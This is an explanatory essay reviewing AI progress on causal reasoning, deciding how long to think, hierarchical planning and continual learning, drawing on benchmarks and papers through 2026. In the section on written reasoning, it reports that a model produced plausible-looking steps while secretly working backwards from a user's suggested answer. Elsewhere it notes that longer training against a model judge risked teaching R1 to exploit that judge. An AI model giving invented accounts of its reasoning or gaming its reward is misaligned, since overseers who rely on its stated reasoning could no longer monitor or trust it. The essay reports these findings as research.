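A high overall score on CLadder is therefore poor evidence of causal reasoning. But on counterfactuals with fixed rules, the classifier did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 got 94 percent right when it could reason at length. The classifier's shortcuts can't explain that result, and the large gain from extended reasoning suggests that the model was working out the answers.

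Clarke and colleagues also gave models CounterBench, a similar test with abstract variable names, and asked for one-word answers. Every commercial model scored between 48.6 and 52.2 percent, about the 50 percent expected from guessing. Clarke and colleagues took this as evidence that success on CLadder does not carry over to other tests. But it is odd that GPT-5.6 Sol with extended reasoning did hardly better than GPT-3.5, and that the simple classifier scored 79.1 percent. The test or the one-word format may be partly responsible for the low scores.

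### Finding new causes

Corr2Cause tests whether a model can work out causes from correlations. As *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) explains, each question states which variables are correlated and which are independent, and the model has to decide whether a causal claim follows. Early language models often answered that the claim did not follow, whatever the question. Training on the test's own examples helped, but the benefit largely disappeared when researchers reworded the questions or renamed the variables. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than conventional ones.

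With real data, the software still needs some causal assumptions. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes networks that can estimate the effect of a treatment from a new dataset without further training. Researchers then don't have to build a separate analysis for each problem, but Pearl's limit still applies. Given the hospital's table, such a network would still need an assumption about whether severity came before or after treatment.

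An agent that can experiment has an easier task. Psychologists study this with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts the right objects on it. The rule may be that any one of these objects is enough, or that it takes two together. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language-model agents reliably found rules of the first kind but failed on the second. Young children explore with fewer preconceptions, but adults have the same bias as the models, so this weakness hardly separates the models from human-level AI.

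The strongest recent evidence comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person, as long as it could keep its reasoning between moves. Players find out what each action does by trial and error, which is learning by intervention, though in small and orderly worlds.

Models did much worse when they had to judge causes from pictures. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, gave models several tasks from research on human thinking, including these three on physical and causal judgement:

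- Will this tower of blocks stay up? People were right 66 percent of the time, and GPT-4V and Claude 3 did only slightly better than chance.
- How many blocks would fall if someone removed a particular one? GPT-4V came close to people's accuracy, but most of the models gave the same answer every time when asked how far one block was responsible for holding up the rest.
- Would ball B have gone through the gate if ball A had not been there? GPT-4V answered with complete certainty that it would, whatever the picture showed.

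These models are long out of date, and some could not count the blocks or tell which way the balls were moving. It is often unclear whether they misunderstood the causes or misread the scene, and the same is true of newer models' mistakes about pictures and video.

### Does a capable agent need a causal model?

Pearl also claimed that a system needs a causal model to cope with changed conditions. Richens and Everitt proved a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024).

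Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the barometer falls. This works well until a child starts playing with the needle. A person who knows about the child and knows that barometers don't cause rain will ignore the reading, but someone who has learned only that low readings and rain go together has no reason to ignore it. A person has to know which things affect which to keep making good decisions after any such change.

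The proof infers the causal model from an agent's decisions. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 50 percent, and a machine makes it rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If an agent that always decides optimally starts taking the umbrella at q = 0.375, it must be treating the natural chance of rain as 20 percent, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. One can repeat this test after changing the clouds or the barometer. If the switching point moves, the thing that changed affects the rain. With enough such changes, one can reconstruct the whole causal graph and its probabilities.

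Real agents make mistakes, so a second theorem allows for some regret, the amount by which the agent's expected payoff falls below the best possible. The reconstructed probabilities are then slightly wrong, and when regret is small, the possible error grows in proportion to it. A third theorem shows the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient to find good decisions.

The result depends on several assumptions:

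- The agent's decision doesn't affect the things that determine its payoff. Taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather, but a move in a game changes the game. Richens and Everitt expected that the proofs would extend to such cases.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent copes with every change of a certain broad kind to any relevant variable, including variables it cannot see.
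- It knows what has changed. This makes the agent's task easier, so an agent that copes without being told needs at least as much causal knowledge.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions in which a cause never affects the best decision.

The third assumption is the most demanding, and people don't meet it either. A doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment needs to know a lot about how diseases and symptoms are connected, but no doctor can cope with every possible change. Richens and Everitt expected that agents that cope with fewer changes would have learned only part of the causal model. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), shows that what an agent must learn also depends on its task. An agent that only maximizes its immediate payoff can behave optimally without learning how its actions change the world.

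The theorem supports Pearl's claim that machines need causal models, but also his critics' view that machines can learn them. It holds for any design and any method of training, so nobody has to build in a causal graph. This fits well with Interstice's guess that a successful network ends up with something that does the job of a causal model. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a network, and training can't produce one if the data leave the causal structure open, as the hospital's table does. "Learned" also has a weak meaning here, because the causal model may exist only in the pattern of the agent's decisions, rather than as an identifiable part of the network.

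The verdict on causal reasoning is "tests passed, ability disputed". Recalling known causes is the clearest success, and it came mainly from scaling. AI models became much better at calculating with a given causal model once developers trained them to reason at length, but the best-known test of this skill has too many shortcuts to settle the dispute. In small games where they can experiment, the best models discover causes about as efficiently as people. It is much less clear how well they would do with scientific data on an unanswered question, because the most direct tests used old models and did not compare them with scientists working on the same problem.

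## Deciding what to think about, 1991 to 2026

The second of Russell's four breakthroughs was a machine that usefully directs its own thinking. Rohin Shah's summary of the book describes this as working out what to think about next. McCarthy's entry on introspection was a forerunner of this idea.

People constantly decide what to think about, and don't notice they are doing it. Someone taking an exam skips a question they're stuck on, checks an answer that looks too large, and doesn't spend ten minutes on a question worth one mark. A program that lacks this ability may contain all the information needed to solve a problem and still waste time on the wrong parts of it.

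### What a thought is worth

Russell had worked on this long before listing it as a gap. With Eric Wefald, he published the paper *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and a book, *Do the Right Thing*, in the same year. Their theory treats thinking as an action that has a price:

value of a computation = expected value of the action chosen after it − expected value of the action chosen without it − cost of the time it takes

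Suppose the best action a program has found is worth 50, and thinking longer has a 30 percent chance of revealing one worth 60. If it thinks longer, the expected value of its best action is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 50 = 53, a gain of 3. If the delay reduces that value by 2, thinking has a net value of +1 and the program should do it. If the delay reduces it by 4, the net value is −1 and the program should act at once.

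A computation that can't change the decision has negative value because it takes time. If the program could only discover an action worth 49, it would still do what it was already going to do. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999) summarises the ideal procedure as repeatedly carrying out the computation with the highest value until all the values are negative, and then acting.

The program can't know what a computation will reveal before doing it, so it has to estimate this, and the estimate must itself take little computation. One shortcut is to assume that the next computation will be the last. Hay, Russell and colleagues point out in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that a program using this shortcut tends to stop too early. For example, if the best option looks worth 50, an alternative looks worth 45, and one check can raise the alternative's estimate by at most 4, no single check can put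 the alternative ahead. Two checks could, but the program doesn't run the first because it assumes there won't be a second.

They also proved that the average number of steps the ideal program spends thinking can't exceed the value of complete knowledge divided by the penalty for each step. If complete knowledge would improve the decision by 3 and the penalty is 0.1, the average is at most 30 steps. In some problems, though, there is no limit on how long a single run can take, because the evidence may keep balancing out.

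Russell and Wefald used the theory to control a program's search in the board game Othello, with encouraging results. Go programs of the 2000s used a bandit method to choose which moves to simulate, but Hay and colleagues argued that this method was designed for a different problem. Bandit methods avoid options that look poor because a gambler loses money on every bad choice, whereas simulating a poor move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit methods also have no rule for when to stop simulating. Rules based on the theory did better in Go.

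By 2019, researchers had a good account of what it means to manage one's thinking, but they had no system that could do it outside board games and similar problems, where it is relatively easy to say what the possible computations are and how much they might help.

### Reasoning on request

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, so it can't do more for a harder question if it has to answer immediately. Writing down intermediate steps lets it do more, because each step adds computation and becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next one.

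Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to do this by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. One test question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only the answers, but when they included the reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On a collection of school maths problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. It did not help models much smaller than 100 billion parameters, which wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

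The group then tried to find out why it worked. They had the model write a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no content, and it did no better than without any reasoning. Writing the reasoning after the answer did not help either. So the model was using what it had written, and more computation alone was not enough.

This was very different from what Russell had asked for, because the person who wrote the prompt still decided that the model should reason and showed it how.

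### Reinforcement learning on long reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that reinforcement learning taught the model to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one was not working. These are decisions about what to think about next. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high school students, GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74.4 percent, with one attempt per problem.

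OpenAI published few details of the training. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a language model that had only learned to predict text, and asked it to write its reasoning and then its answer. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program rewarded each attempt for having a correct final answer and for keeping to the format, and compared its reward with the others:

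advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If 12 are right, the advantages are about 0.6 and −1.7. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, so a rare success on a hard problem has a large effect.

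An attempt in which the model happens to check its work and catch an error is more likely to end in a right answer, so training reinforces checking even though the reward doesn't explicitly include checking or backtracking. The model's reasoning grew longer throughout training, and the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when going back over its work. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

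This model, R1-Zero, sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, and was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, in four stages:

1. It trained the original model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions, kept the best, and trained on these together with other kinds of text, about 800,000 samples in all according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey its authors have since updated.
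4. It used reinforcement learning again, now also rewarding answers that other models judged helpful and safe.

R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero, so the extra stages mainly made the model more pleasant to use. On the 2025 contest, which took place after its training, R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, compared with 6.2 for human participants.

R1 also used more tokens on harder questions. It used fewer than 100 for questions such as 1 + 1, fewer than 7,000 for the simpler problems from the maths contests of 2024, and more than 18,000 for the hardest. Extra computation helped GPT-4o, an older model, much less. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each AIME problem raised its score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. Each attempt started from scratch, so the model could not correct mistakes it had made in earlier ones.

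### Who decides how much to think

By late 2026, developers had handed much of this decision to the models. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude judges for each request whether to think and for how long. This feature is always on in Claude Fable 5.2. Developers could once set a fixed budget of thinking tokens, but Fable 5 returns an error if they try, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. *Adaptive thinking*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, which also sells access to the models, reports that letting Claude decide works reliably better than setting a fixed budget, but gives no figures.

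Users still have some control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of effort, from "low" to "max", and Anthropic has a similar setting. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that in the company's programming tool, a higher level makes Claude reason for longer, read more files, check more of its work and get further through a task before asking the user anything.

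Some engineers have gone back to Russell and Wefald's 1991 theory when building agents. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) uses the theory's comparison of benefit and cost to design an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Thinking and acting are hard to separate for such an agent, because it may have to open a menu to see what is in it, and a tool that returns information may also click on something.

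The effort settings let a person decide how hard the machine should think, but this does not by itself show that the gap is still open. The value of a computation depends on how much a better answer is worth, and often only the user knows that. An employer may likewise tell a very capable accountant to make a rough estimate or to check every receipt, but the accountant still has to decide which receipts look suspicious.

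*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025), since updated with newer models, tests models on 200 problems in maths, programming and science. GPT-5.5 on medium effort solved 86 percent, using an average of 4,692 tokens per problem, and the whole run cost $28.20. On the highest setting it solved 90 percent, using 13,271 tokens per problem, for $79.60. The eight additional right answers cost about $6.40 each, compared with 16 cents for each right answer on medium effort. The extra money is worth paying for a question about a bridge design, but not for a quiz.

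### Too much thought on easy questions

A better reason for doubt is that models think too long about questions that plainly don't need it. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, tested 33 models on easy questions, such as the length of a one-metre rod in centimetres, and on hard ones, such as logic puzzles and contest maths. Most of the reasoning models wrote more than 1,300 tokens of reasoning on an average easy question. Some models can run with or without reasoning, which makes it possible to see what the reasoning was worth:

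| | Easy, without reasoning | Easy, with reasoning | Reasoning tokens on easy questions | Hard, without reasoning | Hard, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 | 32.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 | 18.9% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 | 14.0% | 47.7% |

Reasoning added about 2 points on the easy questions and between 26 and 37 on the hard ones. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a new easy question only if a model without extended reasoning had answered it correctly all eight times, and they kept a type of puzzle only if a small reasoning model had beaten a large model that didn't reason. Even so, a thousand tokens seems excessive for converting metres to centimetres.

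No model did well on both halves of the test. OpenAI's o3 had the best combined score, 71.1 out of 100, and used only 235 tokens on an average easy question. How much those tokens count against a model depends on the penalty per token, which the researchers had to choose. Under their scoring, a right answer after 235 tokens of reasoning is worth about three quarters of one that took none. They also tried several ways of making models think less about easy questions, but these often made the models worse at hard ones.

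DeepSeek's training method may explain why this happens. The theory subtracts a penalty for time, but R1-Zero's reward didn't. A right answer earned the same reward whether it took 100 tokens or 30,000, so training didn't reward stopping early as long as more checking might help. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 overthinks simpler questions, and expected that taking token count into account during training would widen the difference between easy and hard questions.

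Models can also spend their thinking on the wrong things. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), some get stuck repeating the same reasoning and then give a wrong answer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study of models that gave up too soon on one line of thought and jumped to another. Their wrong answers contained 225 percent more tokens than their right ones and 418 percent more changes of direction. This doesn't prove the jumping caused the mistakes, because hard problems also lead people to think longer, and to change their approach and fail more often. But the same review mentions other work in which accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, with errors accumulating from step to step.

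Newer and larger models waste fewer tokens. On Du and colleagues' problems, Claude Opus 4.6 used 28,582 tokens on average and Opus 4.7 used 7,481, while accuracy fell from 84.5 to 83.0 percent. In the Qwen3.5 family, the largest model was right three times as often as the smallest and wrote less than a quarter as much. Models from different developers still differed widely. A version of DeepSeek V4 needed 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 to reach about the same accuracy. Du and colleagues picked problems on which output length differed a lot between models, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary use.

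### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

All of this assumes that the text a model writes is the thinking that leads to its answer. The experiment with the dots suggests that it usually is, at least for problems too hard to solve in one go. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers and found that 48 were sound and two had reached the right answer by luck.

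The steps a model writes out don't always match how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation it couldn't do, along with an answer suggested by the user. The model wrote what looked like ordinary steps, but internally it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to pick an intermediate result that would lead to it. OpenAI saw o1's hidden reasoning as a way to monitor the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible".

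This matters more for McCarthy's version of the gap than for Russell's. A model that sometimes gives an invented account of its reasoning is unreliable at introspection, but Russell asked only that the thinking be useful. People also give false explanations of how they reached a conclusion, and can still be good at solving problems.

### A breakthrough or more scaling

When o1 appeared, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* discussed whether it was a new paradigm. The organisers described it as the full realisation of step-by-step reasoning, an existing idea that OpenAI had applied in training as well as in use. They were also puzzled that o1 did so much better on maths and programming contests than on their own puzzles.

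Commentators who did see a new paradigm mostly pointed to o1's steady improvement with more computation per problem. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge described longer thinking as a strikingly good substitute for more training. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company wanted later models to think for hours, days or even weeks. *o1* (2024) quotes him defending the expense by asking what people would pay for a new cancer drug, which is Russell and Wefald's argument in everyday terms.

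Others found the method familiar. In a forum on computer-checked proofs, Jason Rute wrote that it closely resembled what already worked in that field, which was search at the time of use combined with self-improvement through reinforcement learning (*OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024). In 2019 Sutton had recommended the same two general methods, search and learning, so those who agreed with him could count the result as a success for scaling.

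DeepSeek's own explanation is somewhere in between. Its researchers concluded that the original language model already had the potential for complex reasoning, and that bringing it out took hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computation. The original model's training data included a lot of mathematics and code, and many web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. The model could therefore already produce some good reasoning for further training to reinforce.

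The training of R1-Zero is the best evidence that scaling language models alone would not have been enough. The model's AIME score rose fivefold while its number of parameters stayed the same. A much larger model trained only to predict text might eventually have reached the same score, but nobody has shown that it could at a practical cost. The new method still needed a large language model to start from. For this item, Shah's suggestion that learning alone might be enough was close to the truth, because researchers only had to find out what to reward and did not program in a theory of what to think about.

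The verdict is "closed with a further idea added" for problems whose answers a computer can check. The best models choose their next step well on these problems, detect many of their own mistakes and use more computation where it is needed, though they still waste some on easy questions. The evidence is weaker for work such as writing, where DeepSeek had no reliable reward. It used another model as the judge, but only for the last 400 training steps, because longer training risked teaching R1 to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

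## Planning over long periods, 1999 to 2026

Russell's example of long-range planning was driving to work, which people do by thinking at many levels, from steering to the whole trip. He told getAbstract that machines were "mostly unable to create these levels of abstraction and to move seamlessly among them". Creating levels and moving among them are different abilities. For example, a new employee can follow a company's procedures and break each one into smaller jobs without being able to write the procedures.

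### What levels save

If a plan has 12 steps with 10 choices at each, there are 10^12 possible plans. A computer that checks a million per second would need more than 11 days to check them all.

The planner could instead divide the job into three stages with 10 options for each, such as taking the train for the first stage of a journey. It would compare the 10^3 combinations of options and pick one, then work out the four steps of each stage separately, checking 10^4 possibilities three times. That makes 10^3 + 3 × 10^4 = 31,000 possibilities, which the same computer could check in about 0.03 seconds.

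This works only if the planner can plan each stage mostly independently of the others. A traveller who plans the trip to the airport separately from the trip home, for example, might take the train because it is cheap and then land after the last train back.

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave the idea an exact form in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). They defined an option as a combination of three things:

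- an initiation set *I*, the situations in which the option may start
- a policy *π*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation while the option is running
- a termination condition *β*, which gives the probability of stopping in each situation

An option for leaving a room can start anywhere in the room, moves towards the door, and stops at the doorway. A single basic action also counts as an option that always stops after one step, so a plan can mix large steps with small ones. To plan with an option, a program only has to predict where and when the option will end and how much reward it will yield on the way.

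Sutton, Precup and Singh used a small grid world with four rooms as an example. Planning spread outwards from the goal one square at a time with basic actions, but one room at a time with options, which are multi-step actions, for reaching the doorways. They also proved that an agent with accurate estimates does at least as well if it abandons an option halfway when switching looks better. Switching in this way is part of what Russell meant by moving among levels of abstraction.

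### Why machines did not find the levels themselves

The researchers had supplied the doorway options, and getting an agent to discover such options from scratch was much harder. Knowing how to reach a doorway is useful because many later journeys pass through it, but an agent learning its first task has no later journeys to judge by. Options also can't raise the best possible score on a single task, since a sequence of basic actions can do anything an option can.

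*The Option-Critic Architecture* (2017), by Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup, presented a way to learn options and the main task together. The options tended to become shorter during training until each lasted only one step, so the researchers added a term that favoured longer ones.

Exploration is another obstacle. A robot that moves its joints at random will almost never open a door, so it never learns that opening doors is worth practising. An agent also can't tell how useful an option is until it has practised that option enough to do it well, and it can't practise every candidate that much.

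### Levels borrowed from language

Language models got around this because people had already divided most kinds of work into named levels. Recipes, manuals and project plans break large steps into small ones. A model that has learned to predict such text can divide "organise a conference" into sensible parts without having organised one.

An agent that has to add a password reset to a website might write a plan with four items: store a reset code, send the email, build the form, and test everything together. It then writes the code for the first item, runs it, corrects the errors, and notes anything that affects the later items. If the email service doesn't work as expected, the agent can revise the plan. Each item is much like an option, since it has conditions for starting, a way of proceeding and a test for when to stop, but the agent describes it in words and nobody has to train a separate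 policy for it.

Developers also run teams of agents in which one agent hands out pieces of the work to others. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, argued in the March 2026 essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long projects are often easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a month's work on an online shop splits fairly well into parts such as the checkout and stock management. If this were always true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubted that it would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs the wider picture might itself take two months.

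### METR's time horizons

METR has the best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity while METR times them, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

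log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the data. The 50 percent time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its odds are even at two hours, 4 to 1 (80 percent) at half an hour, and 1 to 4 (20 percent) at eight hours.

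The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among many people. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. That makes the horizon a reasonable proxy for planning ability, but length is only part of what makes a task hard. GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that were about as long as its horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

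The horizons have grown quickly. The GPT-4 figure below comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the GPT-5 figure from METR, and the Claude figures from Cotra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the last figure, which METR got with an updated set of tasks.

| Model | Year of release | 50 percent time horizon |
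|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon took a little over six months to double. According to Faisal, it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

The figures for recent models are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were hard enough to challenge the model. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and it later warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The updated set has longer tasks, but most of its human times are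 estimates.

The growth is better established than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a forum user called ErnestScribbler reran the analysis, allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people, which would bias the results.

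Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, questioned what a given increase in the time horizon means, though they did not challenge the exponential growth either. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

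### Real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most work. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures from November. Its agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and they failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. These figures are compatible with the September announcement only because the announcement was about well-defined tasks and allowed for human direction.

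In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam used such company data to argue that METR's chart is misleading. Naam compared 80 percent horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's results. Faisal gives the real horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

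The size of that gap is uncertain because Naam did not have METR measurements for these models and converted their scores on a different index into horizons. Employees also sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. But a gap of this kind is to be expected if agents plan well mainly when they can tell whether each step has worked.

METR's latest results support this too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline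 above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below" it. With so few tasks of this kind, it is hard to tell how fast models are improving at them.

### Two very large projects

On some well-specified projects, agents have done far more than a week of human work. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), its creator Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude did this in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

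The other project was a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math presented a version that a computer has fully checked. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, wrote it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

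People supervised both projects and chose their goals, and earlier human work had already settled most of the large steps. The old version of Bun specified what the new one had to do, and was already divided into files and functions. The mathematicians who proved the classification had broken their proof down into theorems and lemmas. The agents still had to put a huge number of small steps in a workable order, but they did not have to decide on the main parts of each project.

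Automatic checking probably helped just as much. Suppose a project has 50 pieces, and an agent gets each one right half the time. With one attempt per piece, its chance of getting them all right is 0.5^50, or about one in a quadrillion. If a computer can check each piece and the agent may try ten times, its chance of getting a given piece right rises to 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9 percent, and its chance of completing the whole project rises to about 95 percent. This assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. For the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, trying again would not have helped, and somebody would have had to find another approach or divide the piece differently.

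### Brooks on programming

The Bun project is also relevant to the sixth of Brooks's hard things, writing or debugging a computer program. In 2018, Brooks wrote that AI was "not even in the same galaxy" as a system that could read, debug, improve and write code. One of his examples was a short function from TextEdit, a text editor included with Apple's computers. From this function alone he worked out, among other things, that the editor probably ran on other systems. He guaranteed that no AI program of the time could do the same.

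Brooks reasoned that if such a program existed, it would be so useful that every programmer would already have it. That was good evidence that none existed in 2018, but it did not show how long that would remain true. By September 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. Brooks had also warned that real software runs to millions of lines, much of it ugly, and that programmers rely on names and comments to make sense of it. Language models are well suited to reading such software because they learn from the names and comments along with the code.

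The verdict on Brooks's item is "closed with a further idea added". Writing larger programs required software that lets a model run its code and see the results, in addition to the reinforcement learning that helped with contest problems. OpenAI's inference tasks show that agents still can't do all the work of a specialist.

### Are borrowed levels enough?

One could object that Russell wanted machines that create levels of abstraction, while language models mostly reuse levels that people created. On this view, hierarchical planning is still unsolved, and agents will get stuck wherever nobody has written down how to divide up the work.

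People borrow most of their levels too. They learn the ideas of commuting and having a career from others, just as apprentices learn the stages of a trade. A machine that could only borrow levels could therefore still do a large share of what people do. But somebody had to invent those levels, and people have to find new ones when they face a problem that is new to everyone.

Robots are a good test because language covers only the upper levels of what they do. Most people could describe how to clear a table, but not how to move each finger while picking up a plate. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google gave a robot skills such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. A language model rated how useful each skill would be as the next step, and a second network estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from its current position. In a mock kitchen,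 the system chose a correct plan for 84 percent of instructions and carried out 74 percent. In a real kitchen, it still planned correctly 81 percent of the time, but its success rate fell to 60 percent, so the planning drawn from language transferred better than the robot's own skills.

Three years later, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, in jobs that could last 10 to 15 minutes. Its model, π0.5, first named the next subtask in words and then produced the movements. People had again supplied the levels, by labelling the subtasks in the training data and demonstrating the movements by remote control. Driverless taxis, which now make the kind of trip Russell described, also depend on engineers, who separated choosing a route from steering and braking.

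Brooks had set a harder test, in which a robot in an unfamiliar house takes in a delivery of IKEA furniture and assembles it. He listed nine parts of the job, from noticing the delivery to laying out the pieces in the right order, and thought no robot of 2018 could do even one without months of preparation by a research team. Tidying an unfamiliar kitchen is a real advance on what robots could do then, but it requires much less planning than Brooks's test.

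The best evidence that models can discover levels comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games, where GPT-6 Astra had no instructions to borrow from and invented its own shorthand for planning. Anthropic's models' solutions to open problems in black-hole physics are similar evidence, since nobody could have told the models in advance which intermediate results they would need. In both cases, though, a model can try out ideas easily and soon find out whether they work. A robot in an unfamiliar house learns much more slowly from its mistakes, and so does a researcher who has to decide what to work on for the next year.

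The verdict on using levels is "closed with a further idea added" for tasks of up to about a week with clear criteria for success. Scaling supplied the levels, and reinforcement learning and agent software made models much better at working through them. The verdict on discovering levels is "open". Models can discover levels in small games and in parts of mathematics and physics, but they have not been shown to do so as well as people in the physical world or in work where it takes months to find out whether a plan worked.

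## Learning without forgetting and building on what was learned, 1989 to 2026

Someone who speaks French and then learns Spanish can normally still speak French, and knowing French makes Spanish easier because the two languages have similar words and grammar. Researchers call it continual learning when a system keeps its old skills while learning new ones. Cumulative learning, which is on Russell's list, means using the concepts one already has to learn new ones, as a French speaker does when learning Spanish.

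A machine can keep what it has learned without being able to build on it, and the reverse is also possible, though people often treat the two abilities as one gap. A filing cabinet keeps every document, but no document makes the next one easier to understand. A language model that learned algebra in training can use it to follow a physics paper in its prompt, but it usually can't recall the paper in the next conversation.

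### Why networks forget

A neural network uses the same weights to produce many different answers, so changing them for a new task can make it worse at an old one.

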